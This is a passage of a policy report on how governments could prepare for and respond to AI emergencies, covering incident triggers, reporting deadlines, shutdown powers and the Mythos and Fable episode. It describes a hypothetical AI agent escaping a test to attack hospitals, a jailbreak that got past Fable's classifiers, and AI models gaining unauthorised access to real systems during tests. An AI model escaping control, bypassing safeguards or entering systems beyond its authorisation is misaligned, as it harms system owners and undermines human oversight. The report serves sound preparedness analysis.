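| The agent reaches several essential services or keeps spreading | Ministers meet, consider wider shutdowns and contact other governments | Lead minister |

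Setting a trigger involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed emergencies. Suppose officials receive 1,000 worrying reports a year, two of which are the start of a real emergency. A broad trigger that catches 95% of emergencies but responds to 5% of the other reports would cause about 50 false alarms a year and miss one emergency a decade. A narrow trigger that catches 60% of emergencies and responds to 0.2% of the other reports would cause only two false alarms a year, but would miss an emergency about every 15 months.

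Whether a trigger should be broad or narrow depends on what it sets off. If a false alarm costs £50,000 in staff time, 50 a year cost £2.5 million, which is a low price for the protection. If each one shuts down data centres at a cost of £50 million, the total is £2.5 billion. Officials should therefore use broad triggers for calling in specialists and sharing information, and narrow ones for shutdowns.

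Chatham House, a London think tank, wants some emergency powers to start automatically when agreed conditions occur. This would stop a hesitant minister from delaying the response, but it would be risky for drastic measures, because an attacker who learned the conditions could trick a government into shutting down its own services.

### Reporting deadlines and the speed of an attack

So far, legislators have done more about reporting incidents than about responding to them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from January 2027. The EU's voluntary code of practice allows two days for reporting serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity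 breach. The Future Society, which campaigns for better preparation, sums up the gap as "reporting is not response". Officials still need a plan for what to do when they receive a report.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company early one Saturday and begins attacking British hospitals. The times below for human decisions are fairly optimistic guesses. The attack times come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest and median runs in AISI's Zero Energy test.

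| Time since detection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Monitoring software at the company flags unusual activity as the agent enters the first hospital network |
| 1 hour | An engineer confirms that the agent has escaped |
| 3 hours | Executives decide to tell the authorities, and someone finds a number for AISI |
| 5 hours 18 minutes | At the fastest Zero Energy pace, the agent controls the first network |
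| 6 hours | British officials connect the warning with computer failures at two hospitals |
| 9 hours | Ministers meet and decide whether to disconnect hospitals across the country |
| 15 hours 24 minutes | At the median pace, the agent controls the first network |
| 24 hours | California's deadline for an imminent risk to life |
| 2 days | EU code's deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
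| 3 days | New York's deadline |
| 15 days | California's ordinary deadline |

The ministers decide almost four hours too late to save the first hospital from a fast agent, but about six hours before a typical agent would finish its attack. They have that chance only because the company called well before any law required it to. At the median pace, an agent attacking one network at a time could get through four networks within New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and 23 within California's 15-day deadline, though it might attack many at once. Both deadlines start only when the developer knows about the incident, and neither state law requires anyone to tell the UK government.

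The comparison is rough because nobody was defending the Zero Energy network. A well-defended hospital might slow it down, but one with old equipment might not.

Giving a duty official the power to act would save the most time. If that official could order the affected hospitals at hour six to disconnect, ministers would decide at hour nine whether to extend the order to the rest of the country. A false alarm would delay tests and appointments, so the official's order should expire within hours unless ministers renew it.

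Slower reports are still useful for learning from incidents that did little damage. The EU code encourages companies to report early by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) told Parliament in October that Britain is considering a similar requirement to report near misses.

### Who would be in charge

Ministers' answers to Parliament early in 2026 suggested that Britain had recognised the risk of losing control of AI but had not prepared a response. In February the government confirmed that DSIT's private risk register included loss of control. On 5 March Kanishka Narayan answered a question about how departments were coordinating their preparations for it. The answer, published on Parallel Parliament, described AISI's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on making AI systems behave as intended, but did not name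 any mechanism for coordinating departments.

The position had improved by October, when the Cabinet Office announced its work on incidents involving AI agents. Narayan called this the "first steps" and said the government would need to find the cause of such an incident quickly, limit the damage and help the people harmed.

The announcement did not say who would lead. In most British emergencies one department takes charge, and ministers meet in COBR, the Cabinet Office's crisis rooms, if the problem is serious enough. The health department, the Cabinet Office or the National Cyber Security Centre could lead the response to an AI agent attacking hospitals. The Prime Minister also has an AI Taskforce, which Lord Vallance chairs. The plan could leave the health department to look after patients and put the Cabinet Office in charge of stopping the agent, since the Cabinet Office houses AISI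 and already coordinates departments.

Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks. They proposed a dedicated emergency unit, regular drills and a clearer division of responsibilities between agencies. In 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for federal frameworks for responding to AI incidents. The Future Society says that no federal plan yet covers a model that crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

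American officials have more guidance on what to do after a cyberattack. A 2016 presidential directive put the FBI in charge of investigating major attacks, the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping victims and ODNI in charge of intelligence. But the directive gives little guidance if a company finds a dangerous ability in a model before anyone has used it. The government can still intervene, as it did when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

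While the attacker is unknown, it makes sense for civilian authorities to lead and the armed forces to support them, as British forces normally do in a domestic emergency. AI companies, hospitals and most data centres are civilian, and a military lead could look to a rival like preparation for war. RAND's players found that mobilising against China would damage the cooperation they would need against an AI agent that nobody controlled. Some officials may still want the armed forces in charge because they have staff on duty all night, secure communications and their own hackers. The plan can give the Ministry of Defence a larger role if intelligence agencies conclude that a foreign state is responsible.

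### Legal powers and the fear of misuse

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already gives British ministers broad powers to make temporary regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting water, energy or communications. The regulations expire after 30 days at most, or after seven if Parliament has not approved them. A serious AI-driven attack could justify such regulations, but the act does not require data centres to install the equipment they would need to obey a shutdown order quickly.

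Passing a new law would take longer. Even the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed exceptionally fast in March 2020, took six days. An agent working at the median Zero Energy pace could get through nine networks in that time.

Some MPs have therefore proposed a standing power, which Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes. The text is in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, with support from 11 others, including two Conservatives. A minister could order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system in it, with reasonable grounds to believe three things:

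- something has compromised an important network;
- AI in a data centre caused the problem or contributed to it; and
- the result could be catastrophic, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or loss of life.

The amendment would also require data centres to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. These duties may be the amendment's most useful part, because an order works only if someone receives it and knows how to carry it out. But the trigger is too narrow for some emergencies, since it does not cover a dangerous model that has not yet damaged a network. A British minister also could not enforce an order against a data centre abroad.

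The proposal did not settle the matter in the Commons. In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

Such powers are open to abuse. Newspapers, banks and political parties keep their data in the same buildings as AI systems, so a minister who can close a data centre can also silence critics. Under Sobel's amendment, the minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. If officials intervened because they believed an operator was breaking the rules, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or order compensation.

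Those safeguards have two gaps. The amendment does not give operators the same right of appeal against the original shutdown order, although they could probably still ask a court to review whether it was lawful. It also sets no expiry date for orders. Chatham House recommends judicial limits, scrutiny and strict transparency for such emergency powers. Making orders lapse after 48 hours unless a judge renewed them would reduce the danger without slowing the first response.

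The government has proposed different powers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that ministers tabled an amendment on 19 October to help them understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, leaving the details to later regulations. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect developers anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for those who refuse. Smith also fears that developers will delay releases in Britain, and cites research that found they had already delayed or withheld 7% of models there compared with the United States.

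Smith's complaint about scrutiny is the stronger one. The government introduced the amendment at the last stage where Parliament could make substantial changes, leaving perhaps one day to debate it. The usual argument for standing powers is that legislators can examine them calmly before a crisis, and ministers weaken that argument when they rush the powers through.

### Telling allies and rivals

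An emergency that crosses borders also requires decisions that no single government can make. Chatham House recommends that states draft agreements now and keep them ready for a crisis. Its model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of gases used in refrigeration. The United States had led work on a full draft years earlier, so governments could move relatively quickly when the politics changed.

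The comparison is limited because negotiators knew which gases they wanted to restrict, while a draft treaty on AI might describe models that are obsolete by the time a crisis comes. Chatham House partly addresses this problem by proposing agreements made of separate parts, so that governments could choose the ones that fit the crisis. For example, they could agree to share technical records within hours without first settling which models to ban.

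Allies could start smaller, with the joint rapid-response teams that Chatham House suggests drawing from the international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes already test models together and have agreements with developers. Britain and its Five Eyes partners would be natural founders because they already share intelligence. The institutes would need more staff and legal permission to take part in a response, since their main job is research.

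Rival governments need a private channel. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Chatham House recommends similar arrangements for AI. If an American AI agent attacked Chinese power stations, Washington would have to persuade Beijing quickly that it had not ordered the attack. A denial alone would not be enough, so officials should agree beforehand what evidence each side could share without revealing its secrets. They also need a line that does not depend on the public internet, and a way to prove who is speaking, because AI can imitate a voice.

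The Straits Times reports that Burnham wants a G20 agreement on AI in 2027. Chatham House warns that large international forums move too slowly to manage an emergency, though they can help countries agree on terms and limits beforehand. Britain could use the negotiations to ask each member for the name and phone number of an official who will answer at any hour.

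## Responding when a capability arrives early

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, an AI model that it considered too dangerous to release. Little of an emergency plan for AI existed at the time, so the company and the US government improvised a response over the next three months. Mythos is the clearest case so far of a capability surprise in frontier AI.

### April and May: a model for defenders only

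On 7 April, Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview, an early version of its Mythos model, had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Mythos Preview could also write code to exploit many of the flaws with almost no human help.

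Anthropic did not think its safeguards could prevent misuse, so it gave the model only to defenders. Project Glasswing began with 11 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could find and fix flaws in their own code before criminals had a similar model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

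On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to a meeting at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about Mythos and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, but Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirming the meeting on television. Many of the executives were already in Washington, so the warning took little effort and would have done no harm if it had been a false alarm.

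Britain's most visible response was to test the model. AISI called Mythos Preview a "step up" in a field that was already moving quickly. The model completed the simulated attack The Last Ones and solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, as daily.dev reports. No model could solve any of those tasks before April 2025, and AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. These results supported Anthropic's main claim, although AISI cautioned that its simulated targets were weakly defended.

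Most of the organisations with access were American, and Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* describes European allies as sidelined. It also reports that at least one group got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's suppliers. When Anthropic asked to add more organisations to the programme, the White House apparently refused. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected in early May in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that officials had used no formal process and cited no legal authority. He called this "basically a licensing regime".

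### The order of 2 June

President Trump made the arrangement more formal with the executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, and 60 days to design the voluntary testing scheme. The director of the NSA would use a classified test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it.

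A May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order also states that the scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

One weakness is that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that government-funded research centres act as independent assessors, and that officials publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A more immediate problem was that agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme, but the dispute it might have prevented began in the second week of June.

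### How Fable went offline

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners, and Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, went to the public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked conversations with Fable 5 and blocked requests that looked like hacking, along with many harmless ones. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

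Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards). Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Bessent. He did so that day and also warned Bessent about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

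At 5.21 pm the next day, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, including people in the United States and its own employees. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. British users lost access too, although AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

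The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reports. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, according to Fortune (2026). Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day.

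### Two accounts of the same day

Administration officials say they spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to act. According to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, the Trump adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak and refused to fix it. The NSA reviewed Amazon's findings, and the government judged the evidence sufficient, according to Digital Today. At a congressional hearing in July, Commerce under-secretary Jeffrey Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said the government had based it on its own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reports.

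Officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. They had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off that company's access when asked. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the NSA was nevertheless pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

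Anthropic's side told Axios that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and did not explain the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The company later tested the technique on other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

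Anthropic has the better published evidence on whether this jailbreak was dangerous. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and agreed that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders ask. But Anthropic had given her the report, and the government has not published its analysis.

A better argument for the government's position is that only safeguards kept the public from Mythos's full abilities, Amazon had got past part of them within about two days, and the next breach might expose more. Anthropic replies that it had deliberately blocked many harmless requests so that a small breach would expose nothing dangerous. It adds that testers, including government testers, had spent thousands of hours without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly.

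The dispute ended with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. That is a small gain for an 18-day shutdown that also left defenders without Mythos 5 for two weeks.

The legal basis was also weak. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Kessler said that the letter had needed no review by other departments, and that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the June order's voluntary route. The scheme began with an explicit promise of no compulsory licensing, but it now carries an implied threat against companies that do not take part.

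### A known surprise that came early

In the Defense Science Board's terms, Mythos was mainly a known surprise. Experts had long warned that AI agents could help attackers more than defenders. In 2025 Anthropic exposed a campaign in which Chinese state-backed hackers used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. AISI had been tracking AI hacking abilities since 2023. The surprise was the timing, because Mythos Preview improved faster than AISI's trend had suggested.

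The board had worried about capabilities in the hands of adversaries, but this one came from an American company that the government had just fallen out with. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while the company wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When talks failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March 2026, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Several agencies, including CAISI, worked around the ban to test Mythos for defence. Dean Ball puts CAISI's budget at under $10 million and writes that the White House had just fired the agency's new director for having come from Anthropic.

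Some existing arrangements did help. Anthropic followed the software industry's convention of giving developers 90 days to fix a flaw before the details are published. AISI already had the staff and simulated networks for an independent test. Financial officials knew whom to call, and Lutnick could use export law to act within hours.

Government and industry had not agreed when a jailbreak would justify taking a model offline. Hersman calls this a "pickup game", in which both sides made up the rules as they went. Rosen and Covino had proposed a council that would meet when an AI incident reached a set level of severity, and a reserve of experts with security clearances to support it. Neither the council nor the reserve appears to have existed by June.

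Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn into an attack?
- How easily can someone find or learn the technique?

As Anthropic describes it, Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first two questions. It might score higher on the others, because a user only had to make a simple request. Officials and the company could still have disagreed about the total score, but they would have known which question they disagreed on. An independent body should be responsible for the scale, because the companies drafting it sell the models that could be taken off the market based on their scores.

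### What the defenders did with their head start

The best figures on fixes come from open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals on its public dashboard for flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models found.

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
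| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported. That total includes 3,225 flaws that Anthropic reported without outside review. Outside firms had confirmed thousands more that Anthropic had not yet reported, because checking a flaw and writing a useful report takes skilled people.

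Organisations that own their code and pay their own programmers did better. In a May update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and that the internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The partners together had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic gave no total for fixes. By contrast, some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

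Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the open-source figures almost five months after the launch and found that the dashboard listed 421 fixes, but Anthropic's detailed ledger showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for a company that sells data on software flaws, but the comparison uses Anthropic's own records. Garrity also accepts that AI is very useful for finding flaws.

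If the dashboard is right, maintainers fixed about 200 more flaws in the following two months. At that rate, the 4,458 reported flaws that remained in November would take more than three and a half years to fix. The real situation may be better, because Anthropic can miss fixes that maintainers don't announce, or worse, because many users are slow to install fixes.

The head start was much shorter than that. By early May OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which reportedly had similar hacking abilities. If open-weight models continued to lag by four to seven months, one comparable to Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November. Project Glasswing therefore gave large software companies useful time but left most of the known open-source flaws unrepaired. In November the NCSC found that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, which is mildly encouraging, though criminals may have found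 the old ones easier to exploit.

### The case that the alarm went too far

The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the press repeated Anthropic's claims too readily. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he calls Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and complains that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check. The complaint about missing details is fair, but the claim about Mythos's ability is harder to accept. AISI's tests showed a real advance in carrying out attacks, and Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Rivals caught up quickly, though, so officials had more reason to worry about the general trend than about one company's product.

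Dean Ball accepts that the public should not get such models immediately but fears government control of them. A software company almost always wants to fix a flaw, while a government may keep it secret and use it for spying. Officials who control access to the best models could therefore leave everyone's software less secure. This worry has a concrete basis in the June order, under which the NSA, a spy agency, decides which models the scheme covers. Ball wants published limits on the government's role and wants independent bodies to do much of the testing.

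Restricting access can also distract from repairs. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that tight controls concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while software stays vulnerable. It notes that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from CISA's 2027 budget, and warns that other countries may turn to Chinese AI if Washington can cut off American models at will. The Glasswing figures support the point about repairs, because finding flaws was no longer the slow part. Still, the Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind, and defenders would have had less time to fix flaws without it.

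### Break-ins during tests

By late July governments also faced the problem of AI models acting beyond their authorisation. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test, Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September.

Anthropic explained the four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its models had been told to treat their cybersecurity tests as simulations, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real, though it found no attempt at concealment. CNN in August and The Indian Express in September reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies'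 systems during tests.

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House responded by working with the companies on safety measures that it kept secret, while members of Congress criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". Britain's main responses, the Cabinet Office's work on AI agents and the proposed powers to investigate incidents, came in October.

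The two American responses are hard to reconcile. The government forced Fable offline over a jailbreak with no known victim, but it does not appear to have issued a similar order after models broke into real companies during testing. It may have had good reasons, since a company can correct a faulty test without withdrawing a product, and a public model is available to far more potential attackers. But without published criteria, developers cannot tell which problems will lead to a shutdown. Limits on who may use a released model would also have done little to prevent the break-ins, because they happened during testing.

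### Overreaction and helpless acceptance

In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, expect more cases like Mythos. They predict that unprepared governments will either overreact, because a crackdown is their only option, or have to accept a dangerous capability, because they no longer have any way to control it.

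Leicht and Phillips-Robins think overreaction is likely when civilian agencies lack technical staff. Leaders then turn to the armed forces and intelligence services, which tend to prefer secrecy and central control. Hurried decisions also depend on whatever officials happen to have heard, which the two researchers call "governance by streetlight". They cite Hassett's response to Mythos as an example of how far some officials would go. Hassett proposed that developers prove their models safe before release, as drug companies must for new medicines.

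Their clearest example of helpless acceptance concerns computer chips. Officials reportedly cited a shortage of computing power as one reason for not giving Mythos to more companies. If the armed forces came to depend on AI during a worse shortage, the government could not get back chips it had already let companies sell abroad.

The June shutdown fits the first prediction fairly well, although the government reversed it within three weeks. The second prediction has less evidence so far, since the chip shortage it describes has not happened.

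Preparing milder measures would reduce the risk of overreaction. On 26 June officials let a vetted group use Mythos 5 while Fable stayed offline. If they had agreed on that group before the launch, they could have begun with vetted access on 12 June and spared defenders the two-week interruption.

### Why biology and open-weight models would be harder

Mythos was a fairly easy first case because the model that finds a software flaw can also help to fix it. A biological version of Project Glasswing would be much less useful. Suppose a developer finds that an unreleased model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, and holds it back for three months. Vaccine makers with early access would not know which virus an attacker might choose. Defences that work against many pathogens, such as disease surveillance and stocks of respirators, take longer than three months to build. The delay would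 therefore help most if the government had already started building them.

The evidence would also be harder to judge than it was for Amazon's jailbreak, which Anthropic could check by running the same requests on other models. Nobody can safely publish a recipe for a pathogen so that outsiders can check whether it works. Hersman expects a period in which "anxieties run high and shared context is low", and those conditions could push officials towards either failure.

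The tool that the government used in June would not work on open-weight models. Lutnick's order worked in less than five hours because Anthropic controlled access to both models, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do. Testers also could not rely on an open-weight model's safeguards, so officials would have to judge an open-weight Fable 5 as if it were Mythos 5, and few officials would let the public download Mythos 5.

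Security agencies might then persuade ministers to ban the most capable open-weight models. People could still download Chinese ones, so the government would have overreacted without controlling the capability. To avoid this, Leicht and Phillips-Robins want CAISI to develop tests for open-weight models now, on the assumption that users will remove the safeguards.

Dean Ball suggests that a closed model's ability to find software flaws should delay its release only if it exceeds that of the best open-weight model in the world. The limit would rise whenever open models improved. This makes sense for hacking, since there is little point in withholding from paying customers what anyone can download, but it would let the least careful developer in the world set the limit for everyone else. Ball proposes the rule only for software flaws. Extending it to biology would be risky because many people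 who would never set up their own model could easily ask a commercial one, so a closed model's refusal could still prevent some attacks.

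## Dividing effort between scenarios and resilience

The dispute over Mythos was partly about whether to hold back a dangerous capability or concentrate on repairing software faster. Risk researchers have argued about similar choices for decades, mostly over medicines, chemicals and nuclear power. Their theories suggest ways to divide a budget, and the Covid-19 pandemic severely tested one country's choice.

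### Anticipation and resilience

The best-known version of this choice comes from the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. In his *Anticipation versus resilience*, anticipation means that a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, as when a government bans a risky drug. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared, and to learn from them. A drug industry that can quickly invent treatments for new diseases is a source of resilience.

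In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky argued that resilience is usually better than anticipation because the future is uncertain. Anticipation works best when people can predict a danger accurately and know what to do about it. If they lack one of these, he favoured relying more on resilience, and if they lack both, relying on it almost entirely. A government that guesses wrong wastes money and may also have banned the experiments through which people would have learned to handle the danger that does come.

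AI-aided cyberattacks meet both conditions fairly well, since they already happen and defenders know how to patch software and restore backups. Loss of control meets neither, because experts disagree about whether it will happen and nobody has a proven way to prevent it in more powerful systems. By Wildavsky's rule, most of the money for loss of control should go into resilience.

But he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. A decade earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had imagined the slightest error spreading through a whole system and causing catastrophe. People would then have to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". This case was hypothetical, not a description of the United States in 1978, but it is close to what many people fear from very advanced AI. Loss of control is very hard to predict, which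 is a reason to rely on resilience, but doing so is risky because the loss could be irreversible.

According to *Risks in the Modern World*, published by CEI, a Washington group that campaigns against regulation, Wildavsky also counted greater wealth as part of resilience. On this view, a rule that slows economic growth can make a country less safe. But wealth helps only if people turn some of it into spare capacity. Britain was rich in 2020, but its hospitals were already nearly full in an ordinary winter.

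### Testing a plan against thousands of futures

Officials applying Wildavsky's rule have to judge how predictable a danger is before they choose a strategy, but robust decision making lets them postpone that judgement. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out the method in a 2003 book, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, for decisions where experts cannot agree on probabilities. Officials using it look for a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

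Analysts start with a plan that officials already favour and agree with the officials on what would count as failure. A computer model then runs the plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different mix of values for the uncertain factors. The analysts search the results for conditions the failures share. Officials adjust the plan to cope with those conditions, test it again and compare the extra protection with its cost. They discuss probability only after this, by asking how likely the bad conditions would have to be for the change to be worth its cost.

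Lempert and David Groves applied this method to the water supply of a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. They found that the local agency's plan would become very expensive if the climate turned much drier, water imports fell further than expected and less rain soaked into the ground, all at the same time. The agency could then consider adding measures, such as using water more efficiently, and decide which warning signs should lead it to do more.

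Lempert and his colleagues often compare plans by their regret, which is the gap between a plan's performance in a given future and that of the best available plan in the same future. A plan with low regret in every future is unlikely to look like a bad choice in hindsight.

AI planners would struggle to copy the full method because it depends on good models. A water agency has them for rivers and rainfall, but nobody can calculate the damage from a swarm of AI agents with unknown skills, and running a bad model a thousand times would only make the analysis look thorough. Officials can still use the basic idea with a few written scenarios, for instance by checking a proposed AI testing law against five versions of 2030. Neither approach covers a future that everyone involved left out.

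### Britain and the wrong pandemic

Before Covid-19, British officials planned for one particular pandemic and relied on that plan to prepare for others. Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its *Module 1 report* (2024) that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

Britain's 2019 risk assessment included a reasonable worst-case scenario of 820,000 deaths from pandemic influenza and another of 200 deaths from any other new infectious disease. Officials based the smaller figure on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread much less easily than influenza. Their expert committee had warned that it could not estimate how bad such a disease might be. By June 2023, more than 225,000 deaths in Britain had involved Covid-19, another coronavirus disease.

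The officials' slogan was "ready for flu, ready for anything", but the influenza strategy assumed nobody could stop the virus from spreading. It set out how the country would cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, and did not plan for mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine. Matt Hancock, health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that this assumption was a bigger error than planning for the wrong virus. Hancock had reason to blame a strategy he inherited, although he had been in charge of it for 18 months. His predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed, and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, "half" agreed.

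The exercises had already exposed much of this. In February 2016, Exercise Alice rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. Participants discussed quarantine and South Korea's recent experience with the disease, and agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing and a briefing paper on South Korea. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. Some were partly done, but nobody wrote the briefing paper. The association representing English and Welsh councils did not hear of the exercise until 2022.

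In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic. Officials concluded that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic, even though influenza was the threat the country had chosen to prepare for. They drew 22 lessons from the exercise and aimed to deal with them by 2018, but 14 were still incomplete in June 2020. The board responsible did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials were preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. Hallett found that the board would have missed its deadline anyway.

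People who distrust scenarios can point out that officials planned in detail for the wrong disease, while those who value imagination can reply that an exercise rehearsed an outbreak of the right kind of virus four years before the pandemic and nobody acted on it. In the Defense Science Board's terms, a large coronavirus outbreak was a "surprising surprise" because someone had foreseen it but the warning was lost among other priorities.

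Some targeted preparation proved useful elsewhere. After its MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea built up isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly expand testing. It used them to find and isolate people with Covid-19 early in 2020. Taiwan had learned similar lessons from SARS. In Britain, preparing to leave the EU without a deal had taken people away from pandemic planning, but the government had also recruited about 15,000 extra staff for that work and could later move them to the pandemic response.

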